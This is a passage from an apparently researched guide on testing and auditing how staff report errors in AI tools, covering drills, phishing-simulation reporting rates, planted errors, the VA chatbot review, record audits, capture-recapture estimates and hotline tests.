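*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide deck from the investment organisation In-Q-Tel, presents a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos. *The Board's Role in an AI Incident* (Brown, 2026) recommends that company directors use exercises to test when an incident should reach them and which committee decides.

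These exercises mostly test what happens once an expert or a senior person knows about the problem, the last step of the reporting chain. That step matters to a caseworker too. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends having a plan for what to do with each system in the meantime. A useful exercise would check whether the person who receives the caseworker's report has the authority to switch off the fraud scores that day.

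The AI developer Anthropic makes detailed public commitments on governance, but they don't include drills. The governance section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to regular internal reviews and an outside review about once a year, but doesn't mention incident exercises. The outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic may well run exercises without promising to, and its whistleblowing policy provides for tests of the hotline, but outsiders can't tell whether an office manager or a contractor has ever taken part in one.

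There seems to be no published trial linking any kind of AI exercise to later reporting, and the National AI Centre gives no results for its own. The reason to run a tabletop exercise is therefore to find the gaps it exposes on the day, which may justify an hour of five people's time.

### Phishing simulations that count reports

Many employers that run phishing simulations mainly measure how many people click on the link, but some also measure how many report the email and how quickly. Click rates and reporting rates can give very different pictures of the same workforce. The table uses figures from the *2025 Phishing Simulation Benchmark Report* (2026) by the security company Fortra, which analysed more than 7,500 simulations with 14 million recipients.

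| Recipients | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Banks | 5.2% | 31.0% |
| Defence companies | 13.0% | 24.8% |
| Insurance companies | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Companies with fewer than 250 staff | 6.4% | 2.5% |

Defence and insurance staff clicked about equally often, but defence staff reported almost 60 times as often. An employer that counted only clicks would have missed the difference. Some of the low reporting rates may not reflect staff behaviour, though. Fortra gives a reporting rate of exactly zero for the gaming industry and for the whole Middle East, which suggests that some companies had no reporting button or didn't record its use.

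Other data give a similar range. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), as quoted by the security company DomainTools, gives reporting rates of about 21 per cent for employees trained in the previous 30 days and about 5 per cent for those who were not. The comparison wasn't randomised, and companies that train often may also have better reporting buttons. The next edition, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), gives a median click rate of 1.4 per cent for simulated emails, but its chapter on these attacks has no reporting rate.

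The 15-month Swiss study by Lain and colleagues included office workers, branch staff and field workers. Those who used computers often and for varied tasks reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails they received. People who rarely used a computer reported 10.2 per cent, and those who spent the day on repetitive work in one specialised program reported only 7.6 per cent. A benefits clerk who works all day in a single case system may be in much the same position as the last group, so an average for the whole organisation could hide the staff who most need help.

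On average, about 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a fraudster targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would receive 8 to 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes.

About 68 per cent of reports were accurate, or 79 per cent if reports of spam count as accurate. The false alarms did little harm because software sorted most of the reports. Of 7,191 reports about emails that weren't part of the study, people had to assess only 689, or about 1.5 a day. Employers can't count on the same help with AI errors, because if software could reliably tell a false allergy note from a true one, they would presumably already be using it to check the notes.

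The study also measured how often employees reported their own mistakes. Some did more than click and took a dangerous step, such as entering a password. Among those who then saw no training page explaining what had happened, 6 per cent reported the email immediately. Nearly all of them ticked a box to say they had opened the link or attachment. Most of the other 94 per cent may not have realised their mistake, so the figure doesn't show how many hid it. But it suggests that an employer can't rely on people to report their own errors promptly, even when they have a button for doing so.

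Employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email reported more emails overall, and Lain and colleagues conclude that positive feedback encourages reporting. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, advice from a British security research centre, also recommends such feedback. But the employees who received it may already have been more inclined to report, because they had to have reported at least one malicious or simulated email to be in that group, while the other group included people who had reported only harmless ones.

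### Why a low rate is enough for phishing but not for AI

A fraudster usually sends the same email to many people, and the security team needs only one of them to report it. But many AI errors reach only one or two people. The table shows the chance of at least one report if each person who sees the problem independently has a 10.5 per cent chance of reporting it.

| Problem | People who see it | Chance of at least one report |
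|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| Fault that affects many claims | 20 | 89% |
| False allergy note | 2 | 20% |

Colleagues aren't fully independent, so the first two figures are probably too high. The third matters most, because a bank with Fortra's average reporting rate can detect phishing fairly well, but a hospital with the same rate would never hear about most one-off AI errors. A good result in a phishing simulation is therefore poor evidence that staff would report a false note.

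### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports routinely test X-ray screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years.

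The software had a target of adding threat images to the X-rays of 2.9 per cent of bags, and the screeners knew that it was monitoring them. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether the software had planted the image. If it had, the screener examined the X-ray again without the image; otherwise, staff inspected the bag. Threats in real bags are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see, so the planted images also keep screeners in practice.

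Planted errors could matter more as AI tools improve, because they might keep staff alert when real errors are rare. A nurse who finds an error in every tenth AI-written note will keep looking, but may stop reading closely after six months without finding one.

Airport screeners' scores on planted images also predict how well they find real items. Auditors tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in 1,184 covert tests, and screeners caught 79 per cent. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. But screeners found planted images more often than real items, so their scores overstated how many real items they would catch.

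One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could make the method less effective. The same could happen with AI. If the planted sentence in a medical note doesn't match the software's usual style, nurses may learn to recognise planted sentences by their style and still miss real errors.

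A reliable score for one person also requires many planted images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener were enough for rough comparisons, provided the images were difficult enough. Decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, required between 159 and 324, depending on the period. A nurse who checks 20 AI notes a day, with errors planted in 2.9 per cent of them, would need 172 working days to see 100 planted errors. An employer should therefore use planted errors to assess a team or a reporting channel, not to rank individual nurses.

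### Could an employer plant errors in AI output?

There seems to be no published study of deliberate errors placed in AI output during live work. The experiments with caseworkers, doctors and radiologists used deliberate errors, but in test questions or selected cases, where a missed error couldn't hurt anybody.

Someone might act on an error planted for a drill. Airport drills avoid this because the planted gun exists only on the screen, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. But a false "no known allergies" planted in a real patient's record could reach the pharmacy or a referral letter before anyone removed it. No safeguard seems good enough to justify that risk, so an employer should plant errors only in the records of invented patients or claimants, and block anything in those records from leaving the system.

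An employer can arrange consent by telling staff that it will run tests during the next three months, without giving the dates. Staff will probably be more careful than usual, so the results will look better than their everyday behaviour. A secret test would be more realistic, but staff who discovered it could reasonably conclude that their employer was trying to catch them out. In a drill about whether people feel able to report, that loss of trust would outweigh the added realism.

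Even an announced drill can affect trust. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. If a hospital did this, nurses might see the reporting form as part of a test of their competence. A nurse who has seen several planted errors may also assume that a real one is another drill and leave the patient's record uncorrected. Staff need a rule to treat every error as real until told otherwise, and organisers need to tell them quickly when an error was planted.

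Finally, a drill should count false alarms, because a nurse who reported every note would catch every planted error. The airport couldn't count them because its system recorded only the total number of bags rejected, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a bottle that is too large. With AI output, the organisers can plant correct items alongside the incorrect ones and count reports of both.

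### A drill for a benefits office

The following drill and its results are invented. A benefits office has 40 caseworkers and an approved AI tool that summarises claimants' letters. The office requires staff to report any summary that omits information that could change a payment.

Over four weeks, each caseworker receives two invented claims among their ordinary work. Both claims include a letter mentioning an illness that affects the payment. The summary of one claim mentions the illness, and the summary of the other omits it. The organiser writes both summaries in the tool's usual style and chooses at random which one each caseworker sees first. The letter appears beside the summary so the caseworker can compare them.

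The office takes these precautions:

- The organiser checks that the invented claimants' details don't match those of any real person.
- The case system blocks payments, letters and data transfers for the invented claims, and the office tests the block before starting.
- The organiser looks at the claims every day and removes each one after five working days.
- The drill stops if a real incident occurs or the backlog of real claims grows.

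At 20 minutes each, the 80 invented claims would take about 27 hours of staff time. Real claimants would wait slightly longer, so the office should run the drill in a quiet month.

All the caseworkers and their union know that test claims will arrive sometime in the next three months, and that nobody will score individuals. Only the organiser, the head of the office, the data protection officer and one IT administrator know the dates and details. The people who do triage don't know them, because the drill tests their work too. During the drill, the head of the office approves any message to the tool's developer or a regulator, so that nobody reports a planted error to them as real.

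The organiser records when the caseworker opens the claim, when they submit a report, when a person first reads the report, when it reaches the right team, and when the caseworker gets a reply. After five days, the organiser tells the caseworkers which claims were invented and asks each of them, in confidence, whether they noticed the missing illness and, if they didn't report it, why not.

These records and answers match the steps of the reporting chain. The results below cover the two days after each caseworker opened the claim with the missing illness, except the last row, which covers the two days after each report.

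| Step | Evidence | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the problem | Corrected the summary, took the illness into account or reported the omission | 24 of 40 |
| Judged it reportable | Submitted a report, or said afterwards that they had thought it reportable | 15 of 24 |
| Knew the channel | Opened the form, or said afterwards that they knew where it was | 12 of 15 |
| Was willing to use it | Submitted a report | 10 of 12 |
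| The recipient acted | The right team replied to the caseworker | 8 of 10 |

Without the follow-up questions, a caseworker who couldn't find the form would look the same as one who knew where it was and decided not to use it. But staff who decided not to report may not say so, since "I couldn't find the form" is easier to admit than "I didn't want the trouble".

### What the office could learn

Ten of the 40 caseworkers reported the omission. With so few people, the true rate for similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 per cent. The table is more useful for finding where reports get lost. Sixteen caseworkers didn't notice the missing illness, and another nine noticed it but saw it as something to correct rather than report. Only three thought it reportable but didn't know where to go. Making the form impossible to miss would have produced two or three more reports. If everyone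 had noticed the omission and nothing else had changed, the office would have received about 17 reports instead of 10. The office should therefore start by helping caseworkers compare the summary with the letter, perhaps by having the tool highlight the passages it left out.

Suppose three caseworkers also reported the correct summary. Ten of the 13 reports would be accurate, partly because half of the planted summaries contained an error. If only one real summary in 100 left out something important, the same reporting rates would produce about 77 reports for every 1,000 summaries, and only two or three would describe a real omission. Staff who expect a test may raise more false alarms than usual, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic. Still, the office should look at the false alarms before encouraging everyone to report more.

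The drill can also test whether caseworkers report an error they know about when doing so means admitting that they didn't check the summary. On the third day, each of the 16 caseworkers who missed the illness receives a second letter in which the invented claimant asks why the office ignored their illness. If 14 of them quietly correct the claim and only two report the error, the office has a problem that a better form won't solve. This part of the drill could feel like a trap, so the organiser should explain it in person and keep the names from managers.

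Even then, the drill is only a mild test of whether staff are willing to report. The invented claimant loses no money, and the caseworker has used an approved tool and knows that tests are under way. Someone who had pasted a real claimant's letter into a forbidden chatbot would have much more to lose. The reporting rate of ten in 40 is therefore probably higher than it would be for errors that embarrass somebody.

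The drill also works only for errors that a person can see in a single case. To test the recruiter, an organiser would have to plant dozens of invented applicants over several months and make sure the software ranked the returning parents last. A tabletop exercise with a chart of who reached interview would take much less work, but it would test only whether recruiters can recognise the pattern when someone shows it to them.

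The office could repeat the drill six months later with different claims. A rise from 10 reports to 14 could easily be due to chance, but cutting the time before someone reads a report from three days to three hours would be worthwhile however many reports came in.

A clinic with six staff is too small for percentages to be useful. It could instead ask one nurse to report a false allergy note for an invented patient, and measure how long it takes someone to warn the other five.

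## How can an audit find the incidents that nobody reported?

Unlike a drill, which tests staff with an invented error, an audit looks for real errors that have already happened. To find the unreported ones, the auditor needs evidence from outside the reporting system, such as patients' records. The clearest AI example is a 2026 review of chatbots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. The inspectors found no mention of AI in staff reports, but they didn't look for unreported incidents. Methods for finding them come mostly from general hospital safety and corporate hotlines.

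### The Veterans Affairs review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots for work that may involve patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in patient details with an instruction and can copy the result into the patient's record. In October 2025, VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began to review this practice. It published one finding early, in a January memo, because of the risk to patients. The memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

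The full review, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. VA can't measure how much clinicians use the chatbots, so the inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other in an internal app. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising a patient's care. Two online discussion groups about AI also had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, points out that this figure isn't in the review and probably comes from adding the two groups' user counts.

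The inspectors then searched the system where VA staff record errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI.

This is not reassuring. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation with a hallucination (false content) rate of 1.5 per cent, in which 44 per cent of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If VA clinicians had used the chatbots for only 10,000 notes, and one note in 200 contained a serious error, there would have been 50 serious errors. Even if staff had reported just one in ten, the inspectors should have found about five reports.

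### Why the search found nothing

The reporting system's drop-down list of causes doesn't include AI. In 2025, VA's National Center for Patient Safety asked to add it, but VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, and the two reached no formal decision. A patient safety manager may therefore classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never record that a chatbot was involved. For example, a reaction to penicillin after a false allergy note could be recorded only as a medication error. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that they didn't yet have the best answer.

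VA also has no label for notes written with AI. If someone reports a false allergy entry, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a chatbot invented it or a doctor entered it by mistake. Without labels, VA cannot search its past records for patterns of AI errors.

The people who introduced the chatbots had little contact with the people who handle safety reports. The centre's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the digital health office, and said that attempts to get in touch hadn't led to a joint working group. Limited resources may partly explain this, since the National AI Institute, one of the two teams promoting the chatbots, had three staff.

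VA had also decided that the chatbots were not "high-impact" AI, a federal category that requires testing before use, continuous monitoring and human oversight. It does classify Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts asked the chatbots to do a similar job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but VA OIG rejected the comparison because chatbots write new text rather than find existing pages. One leader described the approach as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". In practice, this left much of the responsibility with individual clinicians, who had no AI category to report incidents under.

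### Recommendations, penalties and progress

VA OIG recommended that the head of VA's health service:

- define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to them too
- bring AI into existing patient safety programmes, and make sure staff learn to identify and report AI-related events

The department accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target of April 2027 for all three. Its safety centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, run an education campaign, and check for AI when it investigates the root causes of incidents.

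The new guidance will also include "penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI tools". VA has good reason to penalise reckless use, but it hasn't yet defined which uses are inappropriate, and its response doesn't exempt people who report their own mistakes. A doctor who had used a chatbot for something the guidance bans might therefore report the error as a typing mistake, and the new AI category could stay almost empty. VA OIG also cites guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. That guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, which would be hard to reconcile with penalties. VA could reduce the problem by announcing an exemption for prompt, honest reports alongside the penalties.

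Soon after the January memo, the safety centre gained a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and it has since supplied safety information for the launch of new AI tools. Progress since June is less clear. Shortly after publication, VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open, as is normal. FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure* reports that John Bartrum, who signed the department's response, then resigned. In July, FedScoop identified John Figueroa as acting head of the health service. When Bureaucracy Times revisited the review in November, it still gave April 2027 as the target.

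The department wants to extend the AI scribe to more clinicians, so AI-written notes will become more common (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). The scribe has better safeguards than the chatbots, but a nurse who finds a mistake in one of its notes may still have no AI category to report it under.

### What the review could not show

The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, minutes and internal messages. They didn't interview a sample of the clinicians who used the chatbots, or check AI-written notes against patients' records. The review therefore can't show how many notes were wrong or whether any errors harmed anyone.

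The audit also can't explain why no reports mentioned AI. Clinicians may have missed the AI's errors, corrected them without telling anyone, or reported them without mentioning AI. Adding an AI category to the report form helps mainly with the last of these.

VA OIG doesn't give its search terms, either. A search for AI might have missed reports that called the AI "Copilot" or "the note tool". Pennsylvania's analysts found a few AI-related reports in a database that also receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year, so VA OIG may have found none partly because of how it searched. A better search would include the names of the tools and the words staff use for them. Auditors could also read the reports that fit no standard category. *NPSD Data Spotlights*, from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, describes a software analysis that looked for common themes in the free text of 57,234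 hospital safety reports filed under "other".

### Comparing reports with records

Independent reviewers can find unreported incidents by reading a sample of records, listing the harm they find, and checking whether the organisation already knew about it. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this for hospital harm in general, not specifically for AI. It first identified harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. In 2023, it asked the hospitals what they knew about each event.

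Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed results of HHS OIG's 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals gave answers about 266 events. Of these, 49 per cent were missing from their incident reporting and other monitoring systems, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether another 16 per cent had been captured. Hospitals had captured the remaining 94 events, and they were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

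The reasons matter as much as the total. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* lists them as shares of the missed events:

| Why the hospital missed the event | Share |
|---|---|
| Staff didn't consider it harm, for example because it was a known side effect | 46% |
| It was hard to distinguish from the patient's illness | 20% |
| It didn't meet the hospital's criteria for reporting | 16% |
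| The hospital should have captured it, according to its staff | 8% |
| The harm appeared after the patient had left | 4% |

(Fierce Healthcare gives 18 per cent for the third reason.) Staff conceded that they should have captured only about one in 12 of the missed events. A campaign to encourage reporting would probably have caught few of the others, because staff were following their hospital's rules or their own idea of what counts as harm. The same could happen with AI if nurses come to see a false allergy note as a known side effect of the software.

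But the hospitals had a point, because some complications happen even when care is good, and a hospital may reasonably decide not to report every one. The 49 per cent therefore partly reflects a disagreement over definitions.

The 94 of 266 events that were captured, about 35 per cent, also include harm found in ways other than staff reporting. Hospitals' own record reviews flagged 54 per cent of the 94 events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 per cent. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, counted only incident reporting systems and estimated that they captured 14 per cent of harm. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't show that staff reporting improved.

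For AI, reviewers need to know which records the tool helped to write, and VA can't tell them. They also need something to check the records against, such as a recording of the consultation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who used a scribe audited random notes themselves and rarely found hallucinations or omissions. Self-auditing takes few resources, but a doctor who missed an error when signing the note may well miss it again, so a colleague with the recording would be a better judge.

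The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 300 notes and find no serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. In a hospital that produces 50,000 such notes a year, that would mean up to 500 serious errors. At ten minutes a note, the 300 checks would take 50 hours. A computer could do a narrower check more quickly by listing every patient whose AI note has "no known allergies" while the pharmacy record contains one. This would find many errors of one kind, but it wouldn't help estimate the overall rate.

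To find the recruiter's problem, an auditor would have to compare how often people returning from parental leave got interviews with how often similar applicants did.

### Estimating what both methods missed

Record review also misses incidents, but the number that appear in both the review and staff reports can be used to estimate the total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

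Suppose that over one year staff at a clinic report 12 AI incidents. Reviewers who haven't seen those reports search the same year's records and find 40, of which six are incidents that staff had reported. Staff therefore reported 6 of the reviewers' 40, or 15 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 12 reports are 15 per cent of the total:

12 × 40 ÷ 6 = 80

The two methods together found 46 different incidents (12 + 40 − 6), so about 34 escaped both.

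With only six matches, the estimate is very rough. The true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent, so the total could be as low as the 46 incidents already found or as high as about 170. A matching error would also change the estimate, which would rise from 80 to 96 if one of the six pairs was really two separate incidents.

The method also assumes that an incident found one way is no more likely to be found the other way. This is often untrue, because an obvious error is easier for both staff and reviewers to spot. The following invented figures produce the same 12, 40 and 6, but from a larger total:

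| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 24 | 100 | 124 |
| Reported by staff | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Found by reviewers | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Found both ways | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The formula still gives 80, although 124 incidents happened. Most of the matches are obvious incidents, which staff report fairly often, so the calculation puts the share of incidents that staff reported at 15 per cent when it was just under 10. Separate estimates for each group would give the right answer here (8 × 15 ÷ 5 = 24, and 4 × 25 ÷ 1 = 100), but the second depends on a single match, so it would be worthless in practice.

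The estimate can also be too high. A nurse who reports a false allergy note will usually correct it as well, so reviewers who see only the corrected record won't find the error. This leaves fewer matches between the reports and the audit. Reviewers should therefore read the AI's original draft where the software keeps it.

VA couldn't use the formula. With no reports that mention AI, there are no matches, so the formula would divide by zero. A record review could still give VA a minimum number of incidents.

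### Testing the hotline

An auditor can test a reporting channel by sending a report through it. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 large US companies this way, sending each four messages over two months about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes used web forms, or email where a company had no form, and checked the company's response after about two weeks.

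One company in five had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. Most companies that received a message dealt with it. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 10 per cent failed to respond in time. These were large companies, which tend to have dedicated compliance staff, so smaller employers may well do worse.

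Soltes had also planned to test phone lines, but abandoned the plan partly because the written report depended so much on who took the call. One company's line cut out twice, after 11 and 13 minutes, and a night nurse whose calls were cut off like that may not try again.

The messages asked for advice about something that might happen, partly so that companies wouldn't start a costly investigation into invented misconduct. An employer could do the same for AI by asking, "Suppose an AI summary left out a claimant's illness. Who would need to know?" It should send the message through every channel, at least once at a weekend and once from a contractor's device, and measure how long someone who understands the tool takes to reply. The periodic hotline tests in Anthropic's whistleblowing policy could easily include a message like this. According to JD Supra, guidance from 2020 directs US prosecutors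 to ask how a company publicises its hotline and whether anyone has used it.

### Following reports to their outcome

A prompt reply doesn't mean that anyone fixed the problem. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who found during an investigation that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000. The manager thought the loss might have been only $7,000 if the company had properly investigated the first call.

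An auditor can look for such failures by choosing 20 or 30 old reports and following each one to its outcome, even if the system marks it "closed". For the fault with surnames, the auditor would look for the developer's correction and for repayments to the claimants who lost money. In the US hospital study, the inspectors had enough information to do this for 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* also found that 15 of the 94 captured events required a report to the authorities, and that hospitals had reported five of them.

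An audit can also work backwards from incidents that came to light in some other way, such as a complaint or a successful appeal. Suppose ten claimants win appeals because of the surname fault. If the office finds five earlier reports of the fault from caseworkers, the office failed to act on them. If it finds none, it should ask its caseworkers why.

### Interviews and ISO/IEC 42001

Some incidents leave no record. If a nurse deletes a false sentence from an AI-written note before saving it, a reviewer may never be able to find that near miss. An auditor can ask, "When did you last change something the AI had written, and did you tell anyone?" This should produce better answers than asking whether the nurse reports incidents, which invites the nurse to confess to breaking a rule.

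The interviewer should come from outside the team and keep interviewees' names from managers. ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, a study by associations of fraud examiners and internal auditors, concludes that an effective hotline depends on trust. An auditor who gets one nurse into trouble for talking will probably learn much less the next year. Interviews with staff can't give a reliable error rate, but they can explain a count of zero like VA's, which interviews with leaders could not.

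ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, offers a way to repeat these checks. It requires impartial internal audits at planned intervals. The audits check whether the organisation's arrangements for managing AI meet its own rules and the standard, and whether they work. The standard's list of controls includes a process for reporting concerns about AI. The accompanying guidance recommends that this process be open to contractors, offer confidentiality or anonymity, and protect people from reprisals.

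The standard doesn't require auditors to review records or send test reports. An auditor could pass an organisation that has never received a report after confirming only that a form exists, managers approved the policy and staff attended the course. A better auditor would be suspicious of a heavily used tool with no reports and check 50 of its outputs. The standard's main benefit is that it requires the organisation to correct the faults an audit finds and senior managers to review the results, so a problem is less likely to be forgotten when the person responsible for it leaves.

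### When the number of reports goes up

Once VA has an AI category, the number of AI reports will almost certainly rise from zero, and someone will have to decide whether that is bad news. Pennsylvania's figures for all patient safety events show how hard this can be. In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 reports, 3.6 per cent more than in 2024. Reports of serious events rose by 2.4 per cent, but reports of the most harmful ones fell by 5.8 per cent. The preliminary rate of reports per 1,000 days of hospital care fell slightly. Kepner and Jones caution that yearly changes may reflect differences in reporting. Jones told the Betsy Lehman Center that a rise more often means staff are recognising and reporting more events. That is plausible, but the state agency she works for trains hospitals to report, so it has an interest in this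 explanation.

In the invented example below, a clinic's reports double from 12 to 24 for three different reasons. For simplicity, reviewers find every incident in the notes they read.

| | Last year | The tool gets worse | Staff use it twice as much | Staff report more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notes written | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents | 80 | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Staff reports | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
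| Reports per 1,000 notes | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Incidents per 1,000 notes reviewed | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of those incidents that staff had reported | 15% | 15% | 15% | 30% |

Dividing the number of reports by the number of notes shows whether reports rose because staff used the tool more. VA can't do this because it doesn't know how often clinicians use the chatbots. Only the record review can show whether the tool got worse or staff got better at reporting.

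The last row takes a lot of reading to measure. To distinguish 15 per cent from 30 per cent with reasonable confidence, reviewers would need about 120 incidents from each year. At eight incidents per 1,000 notes, they would have to read 15,000 notes for each year, more than this clinic writes. Detecting a change in the error rate is easier but still takes thousands of notes. A large hospital group could gather enough notes by pooling its sites, but a single clinic would have to rely on rougher signs.

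A count of serious harm from another source, such as the number of patients treated for a reaction to a drug they were known to be allergic to, can help explain a rise in reports. If this count stays level while reports double, better reporting is the more likely explanation, though serious harm may be too rare for a small clinic to see a trend. It is also useful to count how many different people report. In the Dutch hospital course, reports more than doubled without any increase in the number of doctors reporting, which the total number of reports would not have shown.

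A high number of reports can be a good sign. Security Magazine describes research finding that companies with more active hotlines had slightly higher returns on their assets. This doesn't show that reports raise profits, since well-run companies may be better both at encouraging hotline use and at earning returns. But it is a reason not to give managers a target for reducing reports, because the easiest way to meet it would be to discourage staff from filing them.
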